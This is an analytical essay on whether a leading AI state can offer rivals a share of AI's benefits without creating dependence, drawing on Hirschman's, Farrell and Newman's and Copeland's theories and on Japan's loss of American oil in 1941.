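# Offering Rivals Shared AI Benefits: Inducement, Leverage and Dependence on the Leader's Technology

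## What a leading AI state can share, and how sharing creates dependence

Artificial intelligence (AI) benefit sharing means giving other states money, applications, models, computing power or knowledge that come from advanced AI. Much of the writing on it concerns poorer countries, and some of the case for it is purely moral. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whoever invented it. States also have strategic reasons to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) mentions winning partners, getting other governments to accept safety standards, and making a competitor less inclined to race. The last is probably the hardest, because a competitor has reason to distrust the giver.

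Dennis and colleagues describe a hopeful version of sharing, in which the leading AI state promises a lagging state part of its profits and some useful technology. The lagging state then has less to lose if it falls short in the race. If its leaders believe the promise, they may do better by cutting their own AI investment and taking the share than by continuing a risky contest. In July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason for letting China have American technology. Washington had just allowed the chip designer Nvidia to resume some sales there, and Quartz reported Lutnick as saying the idea was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that goes with them. Chinese leaders called the remark insulting, and Beijing told large firms to halt orders, according to Tom's Hardware's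 *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. The same shipment of chips could be meant to share benefits or to create dependence, and the buyer cannot easily tell which the seller intends.

### Why a lagging state might act early

A state has a preventive incentive when its leaders see reason to attack or sabotage a rival now because they expect to be weaker later. In AI, the worry usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. If a lagging state's leaders believe that the rival is close to AGI, that AGI will bring very fast growth and weapons nobody else can counter, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead, they will expect to bargain from a much worse position if they wait. A cyberattack on a laboratory or a missile strike on a data centre would still be dangerous, but it would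 seem less reckless to them than if they did not expect to fall so far behind.

Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. He groups the remedies into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker. Sharing the gains is a reward, which makes a future without an attack easier for the potential attacker to accept but doesn't make an attack harder to carry out or more damaging to the attacker.

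An offer to share AI benefits also works only if the lagging state believes the leader will keep its promise. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, describes this as a commitment problem. Countries normally lose trade and military cooperation when they break a treaty, which gives others some reason to trust their promises. A country whose AI had let it outgrow the rest of the world might barely notice those losses, so its promise to share is least believable in the scenario the lagging state fears most.

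Researchers disagree about how strong the preventive incentive is. RAND's study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* estimates that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and finds that a state preserving an AGI monopoly is relatively more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. Benefit sharing would do little in the monopoly case, because the attacker would already have the benefits. Mueller adds that China's leaders might have no interest in attacking, because they could let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage, and count on putting the technology to better use. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts the premise that a large AI lead would give a state much power to coerce nuclear-armed rivals. Fearon expects nuclear-armed states to remain able to destroy one another however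 AI develops.

Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, and a mistaken belief in a decisive lead could still start a war. The belief also does harm short of war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A credible share of the gains would make coming second less frightening, which seems a more realistic aim than stopping an attack already being prepared.

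### The forms of sharing

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers adjust by training the model on data. Training and running a model both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The table lists what a leading state can share, roughly in order of how much AI capability the recipient would keep if the supplier withdrew.

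| What the leader shares | Who can switch it off | Who can see its use | Whether it helps the recipient build its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The payer, for future payments | Nobody, unless the terms require reports | Only by buying what others will sell |
| Finished applications | The supplier, if they run on its servers | The supplier, on the same condition | Very little |
| Hosted access to models | The supplier | The supplier | A little, since the outputs can help train another model |
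| Rented compute | The cloud provider or its government | The provider, in part | Yes, for models; no, for chips |
| Purchased chips | The supplier, for new chips and support | Normally only the owner | Yes, for models; cheap imports may hold back local chips |
| Downloadable weights | Nobody, for versions already downloaded | Only the user, on the user's own machines | Yes, as a base to modify |
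| Technical knowledge | Nobody, once people have learned it | Only the user | Yes, if the recipient also has compute and data |
| Joint ownership | The owners under their rules, or the state where the machines stand | The operator, and the owners if the rules allow | Depends on whether partners share the know-how |

A leading state can share money without sharing any AI. The recipient keeps the payments it has received and can spend them on anything, but it can't use them to buy chips that a government forbids its companies to export. Future payments depend on politics in the paying country. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's long-standing target for rich countries, 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, in 2023.

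Applications and models usually reach foreign users as hosted access, meaning the model stays on the supplier's machines and users send it requests. A person may use a chatbot, while a company more often uses an application programming interface (API), which connects its own software to the model. The supplier handles every request and can refuse any of them. In January 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia and Iran, according to Dennis and colleagues. Hosted access is cheap for the recipient, which gets a frontier model without paying to develop one, but the recipient learns little about how to build the next one.

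Rented compute gives the recipient more freedom, because it can run its own programs on the provider's chips, train a model there, and copy the finished weights home before the contract ends. The provider can still reduce or withdraw the service at any moment. It may also be able to classify what the recipient is running, though the recipient might consider this surveillance. Dennis and colleagues mention such classification as a way to check that nobody uses shared compute to train a high-risk model.

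Chips that the recipient has already installed keep working after an embargo. The buyer loses access to newer chips, repairs and software support, so the harm from a cut-off grows over time. Designers could in principle add hardware controls that limit or report how the chips are used, though Dennis and colleagues say such controls need substantial further research. A recipient also doesn't learn how to make chips by buying them. Single companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, including Nvidia in advanced chip design and the Dutch firm ASML in lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

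An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot recall a copy or see what its owner does with it, but it need not release the next version. Knowledge of how to train models lasts longer, because people can use it to make new ones. But using it requires the other ingredients, and a country can lose it when the people who have it leave. Dennis and colleagues cite one count for 2022 in which only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

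It is hard to say whether joint ownership creates dependence. Several states might fund a common pool of compute, as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, and each would then have a vote on who gets access. But the votes would matter only as long as the member that physically holds the machines respected the result.

The leader and the recipient want different things from this list. A benefit that the leader can withdraw protects its lead but does little to reassure a rival that fears what happens after the lead has grown. Weights, chips and training knowledge are more reassuring because they are harder to take back. But sharing them may also narrow the gap enough to draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, as in models of AI competition that Dennis and colleagues point to.

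### Influence through the power to interrupt

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how voluntary and profitable trade can still give one country power over another. He separated two effects. Through the supply effect, imports can strengthen a country directly, for example by providing materials for its army. The influence effect arises because any sovereign state can stop trading. If stopping would hurt its partner badly, the partner has a reason to keep that state content, and the state may never need to make a threat.

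A country's influence over a trading partner depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and how hard it would be to find another supplier or buyer. Generous terms therefore increase the giver's influence, because they give the recipient more to lose. Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with the countries of south-eastern Europe, which sold Germany farm goods on terms they could not easily get elsewhere. His book attracted almost no notice when it came out, according to Barry Eichengreen, but has since become a founding text in the study of economic power between states.

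A recipient is dependent, in this sense, when losing the supplier would harm it much more than it would harm the supplier. For example, a country might run all its hospitals and tax offices on one foreign company's hosted model while providing one per cent of that company's revenue. If the company cut off access, it would lose that one per cent, but the country's public services might stop for months. The threat of a cut-off would be much weaker if the country provided half the company's revenue or had a second model ready to take over.

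Lutnick's remark fits this account closely. He also said that China was "more than capable" of building its own chips and Washington wanted to stay one step ahead so that Chinese firms would keep buying. In Hirschman's terms, the plan was to make the gain from American chips large enough that Chinese firms would put off developing a substitute.

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways AI sharing can turn into coercion. An arrangement can start on favourable terms and become the basis for a threat once the recipient's economy and public services rely on it. Or the leading state can restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for something. In either case, a country that planned around a benefit and then lost it could end up more vulnerable than if it had never accepted it.

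### Chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman's account deals mainly with pairs of countries. Many goods and services now move through networks in which a few companies, the hubs, handle much of the traffic, and the state that governs those companies gains power that bilateral trade figures do not capture. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that these hubs form without any political plan. New users tend to join the service that already has the most users, and large operators have lower costs, so firms seeking profit build centralised networks that governments can later use.

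A government can deny others the use of a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority, so a state may be able to do one but not the other. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could both collect information and exclude others through SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers, as long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off other states.

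Farrell and Newman argue that network hubs reinforce themselves and resist change in the short to medium term. They set out to rebut the older, more hopeful view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to have several hubs and dependence to run in both directions, with the imbalances shrinking over time. Farrell and Newman concede that networks may change in the longer term, and that their argument hardly applies to commodities with many suppliers and no common infrastructure.

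The power a supplier's government gains from sharing AI depends on what is shared. With hosted models and rented compute, the government can in principle order the company to monitor a customer or cut it off. Exporting chips lets the government cut off supply but shows it little about how customers use them. Cutting off supply also takes cooperation from other countries. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. When users run downloaded weights on their own machines, the supplier's government can neither monitor them nor cut them off.

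From Hirschman and from Farrell and Newman come four questions to put to any offer of this kind, whether it concerns AI, oil, nuclear fuel or satellite signals:

- **Who can cut it off?** The company, its government and any allies whose consent they need may all have a hand on the switch. How fast a cut-off would take effect matters as well.
- **Who can watch?** A supplier that never interrupts the service may still learn what the recipient is working on.
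- **What can the recipient keep?** Installed chips, downloaded weights and trained people outlast a broken agreement. A subscription does not.
- **What substitute exists?** Another foreign supplier will do, and so will an inferior domestic product if the recipient can get by with it. The answer can change within a few years, because a recipient that fears interruption has a reason to pay for a substitute even while the original is cheaper and better.

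## Proposals to trade AI benefits for restraint

How much a country gives up by accepting limits on its AI depends on what it could build without them. A country with no frontier models loses little by promising not to build dangerous ones, and it may gain technology it could not have made itself. China, by contrast, would have to hold back companies that already compete with American ones. Most published proposals for trading AI benefits for restraint suit countries without frontier models and contain much less about what might persuade China.

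Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in which a coalition of democracies shares AI's benefits with countries that support it. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) describes a US-led coalition whose members regulate AI and share the gains. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) considers what the US government could offer allies and competitors, and Dennis and colleagues survey the options more generally.

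| Proposal and recipient | Who offers | What they offer | What they ask | If the recipient breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, most countries | A coalition of democracies | A share of AI's benefits | Support for the coalition's strategy | Not spelled out |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, rivals | The same coalition, once it is well ahead | The same benefits | An end to competition with the democracies | The rival faces a militarily superior coalition |
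| *Chips for Peace*, members | A US-led coalition | Benefits that offset the cost of regulation | Safety rules at home, and no spread of dangerous capabilities | Presumably the loss of members' benefits |
| Justen, allies | The US government | Protection, money, monitored access to models | Secure chip supplies, stronger export controls, action against weaponised AI | No specific penalty, though access could end |
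| Justen, rivals | The US government | Narrow AI models, mainly for defence | A halt to some high-risk development, and no theft of model weights | Penalties agreed in advance, such as sanctions or a lost deposit |
| Dennis and colleagues, states without frontier models | States that have them | Technology and part of the profits | Membership of safety agreements, less racing | Conditional access would end |
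| Dennis and colleagues, rivals | The United States, if it became dominant | Restricted and conditional sharing | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |

The penalties in the last column are the weakest part of these plans. The threat of losing the benefit may be enough to deter a small country, but a rival that secretly continued its own AI programme might not need the benefit.

Justen also questions the second column because the US government doesn't own the frontier models. Unless it works closely with the companies that own them, it may have little to bargain with except higher tax revenue.

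### Why a state would share

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing AI benefits into three groups: helping poorer countries grow, helping them develop and govern their own technology, and advancing the giver's foreign policy. An offer can serve one of these goals and undermine another. Suppose an American company gives a country cheap cloud computing on condition that it uses no other provider and trains no competing model. The United States gains a partner and local businesses get AI, but the country is further from having its own AI industry. Dennis and colleagues note that many technology transfers under the Kyoto climate treaty similarly came with intellectual property terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the green technology.

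A state may also share benefits because a disaster that hurts the recipient would hurt it too. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. It needs no promise in return, since it benefits whenever China uses the data to avoid a crash. An AI system that spots the early signs of a pandemic might be worth sharing for the same reason. Trading benefits for restraint is harder, because a recipient may do best by taking the benefits and secretly continuing to race.

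### Offers to allies and neutral states

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to become militarily superior while offering AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

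*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, describes a later version in which members coordinate regulation and share advanced chips among trusted partners, with universal membership as a distant hope. It objects that a biological weapon designed with an AI model would threaten people whether or not their government had joined. A coalition can reply that it has to start somewhere and that rules among the countries with the best models would cover much of the danger, but this reply gets weaker as countries outside the coalition develop comparable models.

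O'Keefe's plan, *Chips for Peace*, has a clearer bargain. Each government would like the others to bear the burdens of regulation while its own companies carry on freely. Under the plan, states that regulate frontier AI and help stop the spread of dangerous capabilities would receive benefits that, in words Justen quotes, "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". Members would also coordinate, for example through export controls on chips, so that outsiders could not undercut them. A country that cannot make advanced chips could find membership attractive and expulsion damaging. China has its own chip and AI industries, so it would gain less from the bargain and have to concede more.

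Some offers to allies are also meant to hold a rival back. Justen suggests that the United States could give Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, more protection and money in return for a secure chip supply and stronger controls on exports to competitors. Dennis and colleagues also list support for such controls among the things a leading state might seek from its partners. China would have good reason to see a generous offer to Taiwan as hostile.

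### Offers to a rival that builds its own models

Amodei's 2024 plan offered adversaries a deal as its last step. As more countries joined, the coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off taking the bargain too. They would give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits, and avoid a fight with a stronger opponent.

This order lets the coalition negotiate from strength and give up little, but it is probably the worst order for the rival. China's leaders would watch the coalition arm itself and cut off their chip supply for years before they heard any terms. If they expected bad terms, their incentive to act preventively would be strongest during those years. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's more recent writing, arguing that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing "like a closing window".

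Justen would make the offer earlier. The United States could share specialised models that help mainly with defence, and in return a competitor would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the weights of American models. Justen wants to secure the American lead so that American developers can slow down, test their systems and do more safety research. The rival would gain some protection from AI attacks and accidents, but would also help the United States stay ahead.

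Dennis and colleagues are more cautious. They consider sharing with competitors mainly as a way for the United States, if it became extremely dominant, to assure other powers that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They warn that this would be harder politically and riskier for security than sharing with friendly states. That seems right, since a president who proposed it would have to justify to Congress giving China American AI when the United States no longer needed to bargain.

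### Sharing benefits and sharing decisions

Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI. China would worry that the United States could later break the agreement, keep complete control of the technology, and leave China with little in return. The United States might have to share power to get a concession that large.

Justen uses "benefit sharing" to mean giving things that don't significantly change the balance of power between giver and recipient. Power sharing means giving things that do, such as the weights of frontier models, offensive military technology, or a veto over important decisions about developing or using frontier AI. Justen admits that the distinction is blurry. A modest investment is a benefit, but a very large payment that the giver can't take back starts to look like power sharing.

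If China received the weights of a frontier American model, it could use and modify the model without permission, but it would have no say over what American companies built next. A veto over American projects would let Chinese officials block the one they feared most for as long as Washington honoured the veto, though it would give China no new technology. A state that mainly worries about being overtaken may care more about the veto.

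Weaker forms of participation are easier to imagine. Justen suggests letting other governments add tests that American models must pass, inviting their scientists to join safety research, or giving those governments regular updates on American progress. A Chinese scientist who helped design the tests might learn whether a model was dangerous. But unless a failed test stopped the model's release, China would have no control over the release. Joint laboratories and consortia go further by giving each partner a formal vote.

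Most of the benefits Justen lists probably wouldn't cause the United States to lose its lead. The list therefore leaves out unmonitored access to the best models, and Justen treats any seat with real decision-making power as power sharing, even though a serious deal with China may require it. The list is a better guide to what the United States could comfortably offer than to what China would accept.

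### China in Amodei's 2026 essays

In September 2026 Amodei called for frontier AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democracies on safety standards and the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments if their compliance can be verified. The essay also says pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

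Under this plan, China limits how far American companies can slow down. Amodei thinks that, without an agreement, their slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over Chinese projects (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). A six-month lead, for example, would allow a delay of about six months. If China also agreed to slow down, and each side could check on the other, both could take longer. If China then cheated, American companies would presumably speed up again.

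Yet in the same essay Amodei asks Washington to tighten controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he wants no sales of powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The follow-up essay of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the international step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". Neither essay's summary of this step includes a share of AI's benefits. The 2024 bargain asked adversaries to stop competing in return for those benefits. The 2026 proposal offers only mutual restraint, under which China would slow down while the United States kept its chips and its lead.

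In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to provide its models to any company whose majority owners are headquartered in China, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. A 2026 Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

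Some narrower cooperation is still possible. According to Shultz, Amodei told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons. In the November essay, he applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both measures are easier than a slowdown because neither requires a government to risk its position in the AI race by trusting the other.

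The Chinese response to the September essay was hostile. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer quoted in the state-run *Global Times*, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it has a commercial interest in controls. These comments suggest that Beijing saw the controls and the invitation to cooperate as one policy, though they were made publicly in official media and don't show what Chinese negotiators would accept in private.

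Fortune's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments both rejected the idea of a slowdown before their leaders met in September. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering".

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that Amodei relies too little on international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. A pause would give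 Beijing better evidence of good faith than an essay could, but the United States would be using up its lead before it had anything in return. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

### The benefit may strengthen the rival

Any benefit large enough to change China's plans might also help China compete. Extra computing power can train models, and money saved on hospitals can pay for data centres.

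Justen replies that the giver can choose what to share and how. It could offer a model built for one purpose, such as healthcare, or a general model one to three generations behind the best. It could also filter the model's answers, limit its speed, or provide computing power that can run existing models but not train new ones. These limits would work well for a country with no comparable AI. A model two generations old might transform that country's public services without bringing it close to the frontier. But China could already have a better model, and would then have little reason to give up its own programme in exchange.

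Defensive technology is more promising, since a rival might value it highly without becoming more dangerous. Better protection against engineered diseases is probably the clearest case. Cyber defence is harder to share safely because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in other people's. Justen warns that sharing missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back.

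Washington could also offer restraint of its own. Justen suggests verifiable promises not to build AI with certain offensive capabilities. Such a promise could make China safer without giving it any technology, so the objection largely doesn't apply. Verification would be difficult because inspectors would need to see enough of American AI development to be convinced, and the United States might think that access would help Chinese intelligence.

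Rewarding restraint could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. Justen acknowledges that if governments expect a reward for slowing down, they may first speed up to get a larger one. A very generous offer might even persuade a doubtful government that AI was worth racing for.

### The benefit may be too easy to withdraw

Justen notes that access to a hosted model requires more trust than a payment the recipient has already received. If China closed its laboratories in return for such access, it would depend on the country it had been trying to catch up with.

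Justen proposes several ways to make the promise more believable, including a record of keeping smaller promises, treaties ratified by Congress, and international inspectors like those who visit nuclear sites. The parties could also place money with a neutral third party, and any party that broke the agreement would lose its deposit.

The most useful of these ideas is to move in small steps that either side can reverse. China might halt part of its frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. Its security would then depend partly on the capacity it had kept and less on the American promise. But this protection weakens if American developers keep improving their models during the halt. After two years, a restarted Chinese programme might be too far behind for the threat of restarting to deter the United States.

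Even a large deposit might not hold a country to a deal if AI had made it rich enough to accept the loss, which is the commitment problem Delaney describes. Justen adds, without offering a solution, that other states might refuse a deal merely because they believed the United States was close to being that rich. A bargain would therefore be easier to make while both countries still expected to need each other and neither was confident of a decisive lead.

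A mutual slowdown partly avoids the problem of dependence, because neither side would rely on the other for supplies, and if one resumed, the other could too. But it does not settle who stays ahead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. A threat might get Beijing to negotiate sooner than a promise of benefits would. If the threat were to cut off American supplies, though, it would also give Chinese leaders another reason to reduce their dependence on them.

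## Japan's oil in 1941 and the theory of trade expectations

A country that relies on a rival for something vital has more to lose from a quarrel, but it also has a reason to end that reliance while it can. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders tend to keep the peace when they expect trade to continue, and become more willing to fight when they expect to lose it. His most detailed example is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941 and attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

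### Copeland's theory

Liberal scholars of international relations argue that trade makes peace more likely because war would interrupt it. Realists reply that a country that buys its oil or steel abroad is vulnerable and may try to seize the sources. Copeland thinks each side is right some of the time and that both pay too little attention to the future. Leaders may expect an embargo even when trade is large, as he believes German leaders did before 1914. They may also expect trade to grow when it is small, as American and Soviet leaders did in the early 1970s, and that prospect gives them a reason for restraint.

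*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) collects three reviews of Copeland's book and his reply, which explains what he means by dependence. Suppose a country's GDP is 100 without trade and 110 with it, because trade lets the country specialise. If its partner then cuts it off, GDP falls to 85, below the original 100, because the economy has adapted to goods that no longer arrive. Copeland counts the whole drop of 25, whereas liberals count only the lost gain of 10 and realists only the further loss of 15.

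Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that the country could adapt again and get back to 100. Copeland replies that its rivals would have grown in the meantime. If recovery took five years and the neighbours had reached 115 or 130 by then, the country would be weaker relative to them. This reply depends on his assumption that leaders care about national security above all else.

A buyer's fear of being cut off can also help cause the cut-off. The buyer may build up its forces or take control of other sources, and the supplier may see this as a threat and restrict trade, which confirms the buyer's fear. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. Leaders who understand the danger have some reason to be moderate, because the supplier wants a reputation for reliability and the buyer wants the goods to keep coming.

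Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers fought, came close to fighting or ended a long rivalry. He found that economic ties mattered in 30 of them and that his theory explained at least part of what happened in 26, compared with 11 for the realist theory and three for the liberal one. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, points out that the sample leaves out great powers that traded and stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. The liberal theory might do best in those cases. Their omission is a serious problem for the totals, but less so for the detailed studies of individual wars.

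In *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), Copeland applies the theory, which he calls dynamic realism, to American foreign policy from the Revolution to the rise of China. As Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* explains, leaders have to weigh the risk of doing too little to secure the markets and materials their country needs against the risk of expanding so aggressively that they turn other countries into enemies.

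### How Japan lost its American oil

Japan annexed Korea in 1910, seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. Its forces needed far more oil than Japan could produce. Record (2009) reports in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, and that 75 to 80 per cent of those imports came from the United States. The Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) were the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs. They produced 3 per cent of the world's petroleum in 1940, compared with 63 per cent for the United States.

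The United States restricted other goods first. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, and the treaty lapsed the following January. In July 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some kinds of steel and scrap iron. He extended the ban to all scrap iron in September, the month Japan signed a military alliance with Germany and Italy. He added iron ore and steel in December and copper in January 1941. Roosevelt did not restrict most oil sales because he thought a complete cut-off would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies.

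In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina, which put them within reach of Malaya, Singapore and the Indies. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Japanese buyers then needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend their frozen dollars. Record reports that Roosevelt still meant to sell Japan some oil and described the freeze as a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could jerk now and then. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau had wanted harsh sanctions for years, and they refused every application. When Roosevelt learned in August that oil exports had stopped, he let the refusals stand. Britain and the Netherlands also seized Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

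Japan's oil supply therefore depended on the officials who handled the paperwork as well as on the president. Even if Roosevelt had told Tokyo honestly what he intended, Japanese leaders would have overestimated their chance of getting oil. Washington had broken Japan's main diplomatic code in 1940, so it did not need the oil trade to follow Japanese intentions.

Japan could keep only the oil it had stored. Record puts this at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and less if Japan fought a major campaign in south-east Asia. In September, the planning director Teiichi Suzuki told a conference before the Emperor that stocks would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that the military would have no petroleum in two years. By all these estimates, Japan would get weaker by waiting. Japan's naval tonnage was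 also 70 per cent of America's in late 1941, and its planners expected this to fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

The two governments were still negotiating, and the Americans wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that the Americans would next demand withdrawal from Manchuria and even Korea. Copeland counts three rounds of Japanese diplomacy in 1941 and argues that Tokyo moved definitively towards war only in late November, once it was clear that Roosevelt would not relax the sanctions. On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Record considers the raid a supporting move for the main campaign, the conquest of south-east Asia and its oil.

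### Disagreements about Japan's decision

Shea thinks the timing doesn't fit Copeland's theory, because if the fear of losing oil causes war, Japan should have attacked before the oil stopped. Copeland answers that great powers usually try diplomacy first, which fits the talks of 1941. By then, though, the main uncertainty was whether Japan could get its oil back.

Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) raise nearly the opposite objection in *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War*. Drawing on the historian Michael Barnhart among others, they argue that Japan had decided to take control of south-east Asia by force before the oil embargo, which was at most the final trigger. On 2 July 1941, for example, Japanese leaders approved a push south even if it led to war with Britain and the United States. Benson and colleagues also cite a Japanese navy study from August 1940, but that study helps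 Copeland's case, because it shows that the navy was already planning for a cut-off. The navy called the possible loss of American oil and scrap "a matter of life or death" and concluded that Japan would then have to seize the Dutch East Indies.

The July decision is harder to explain by fear alone, because Japan brought on the embargo by occupying southern Indochina. Richard Maass, a reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, suggests that Japan's leaders wanted to dominate the region, and that Copeland's evidence doesn't clearly separate this motive from a fear of decline. Fordham adds that assassinations had helped leave Japan with uncompromising leaders. Different leaders might have accepted American terms under the same embargo.

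Record gives more weight to pride. Japan could have regained its trade only by giving up most of what it had conquered since 1937, and it would still have depended on American oil. Record quotes the historian Ian Kershaw, who writes that Japan's aims in Asia also reflected "honour and national pride". On this account, a more reliable promise of oil would not have been enough unless Washington also asked for less in return.

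Copeland's explanation for Roosevelt's refusal is controversial. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Copeland argues that Japan would have used any renewed supply of oil to attack the Soviets from the east. In his account, Roosevelt kept the sanctions to prevent this, knowing that Japan would probably move south instead. Shea asks what difference trade expectations made if Japan was going to fight somebody anyway. Copeland accepts that Japan was going to fight, and says his theory explains why it fought the United States and not the Soviet Union. This matters for anyone hoping to keep the peace by sharing benefits, because a reliable supply of oil might have kept Japan at peace with its supplier while supplying a war against someone else.

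### Two rival theories

Japan's economy grew from 15 per cent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, ask why a country that was weak but rising would start a war instead of waiting. They do not think pessimism about trade fully explains this, because war is also very costly and a weak country will probably lose.

In Monteiro and Debs's model, a weaker state invests in its economy and a stronger state can take part of the proceeds, for example through tariffs or sanctions. The stronger state cannot credibly promise to take less. If the weaker state expects to keep only half of what an extra investment produces, it will invest only when the investment yields at least twice its cost, so its economy grows less than it could. War would be costly too, but the winner could invest afterwards without losing the proceeds. War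 breaks out when the expected gain from freer investment exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Weakness makes this more likely because a weak state keeps less of its output in peacetime. They think the danger is smaller when the weaker state controls resources of its own, or when international institutions make it harder for the stronger state to single out one country.

In Benson and colleagues' model of growing dependence, two states trade while bargaining over a political dispute, and each would have to pay to adjust if the trade ended. If that cost is high but stable, the dependent state makes concessions and there is no war. If the state expects the cost to jump, it also expects to make larger concessions later, so it asks for compensation now. It fights when even getting everything it wants in today's negotiations would not make up for its expected losses. For this to happen,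 the jump must be likely to come soon and large enough to outweigh the damage from fighting and the loss of trade.

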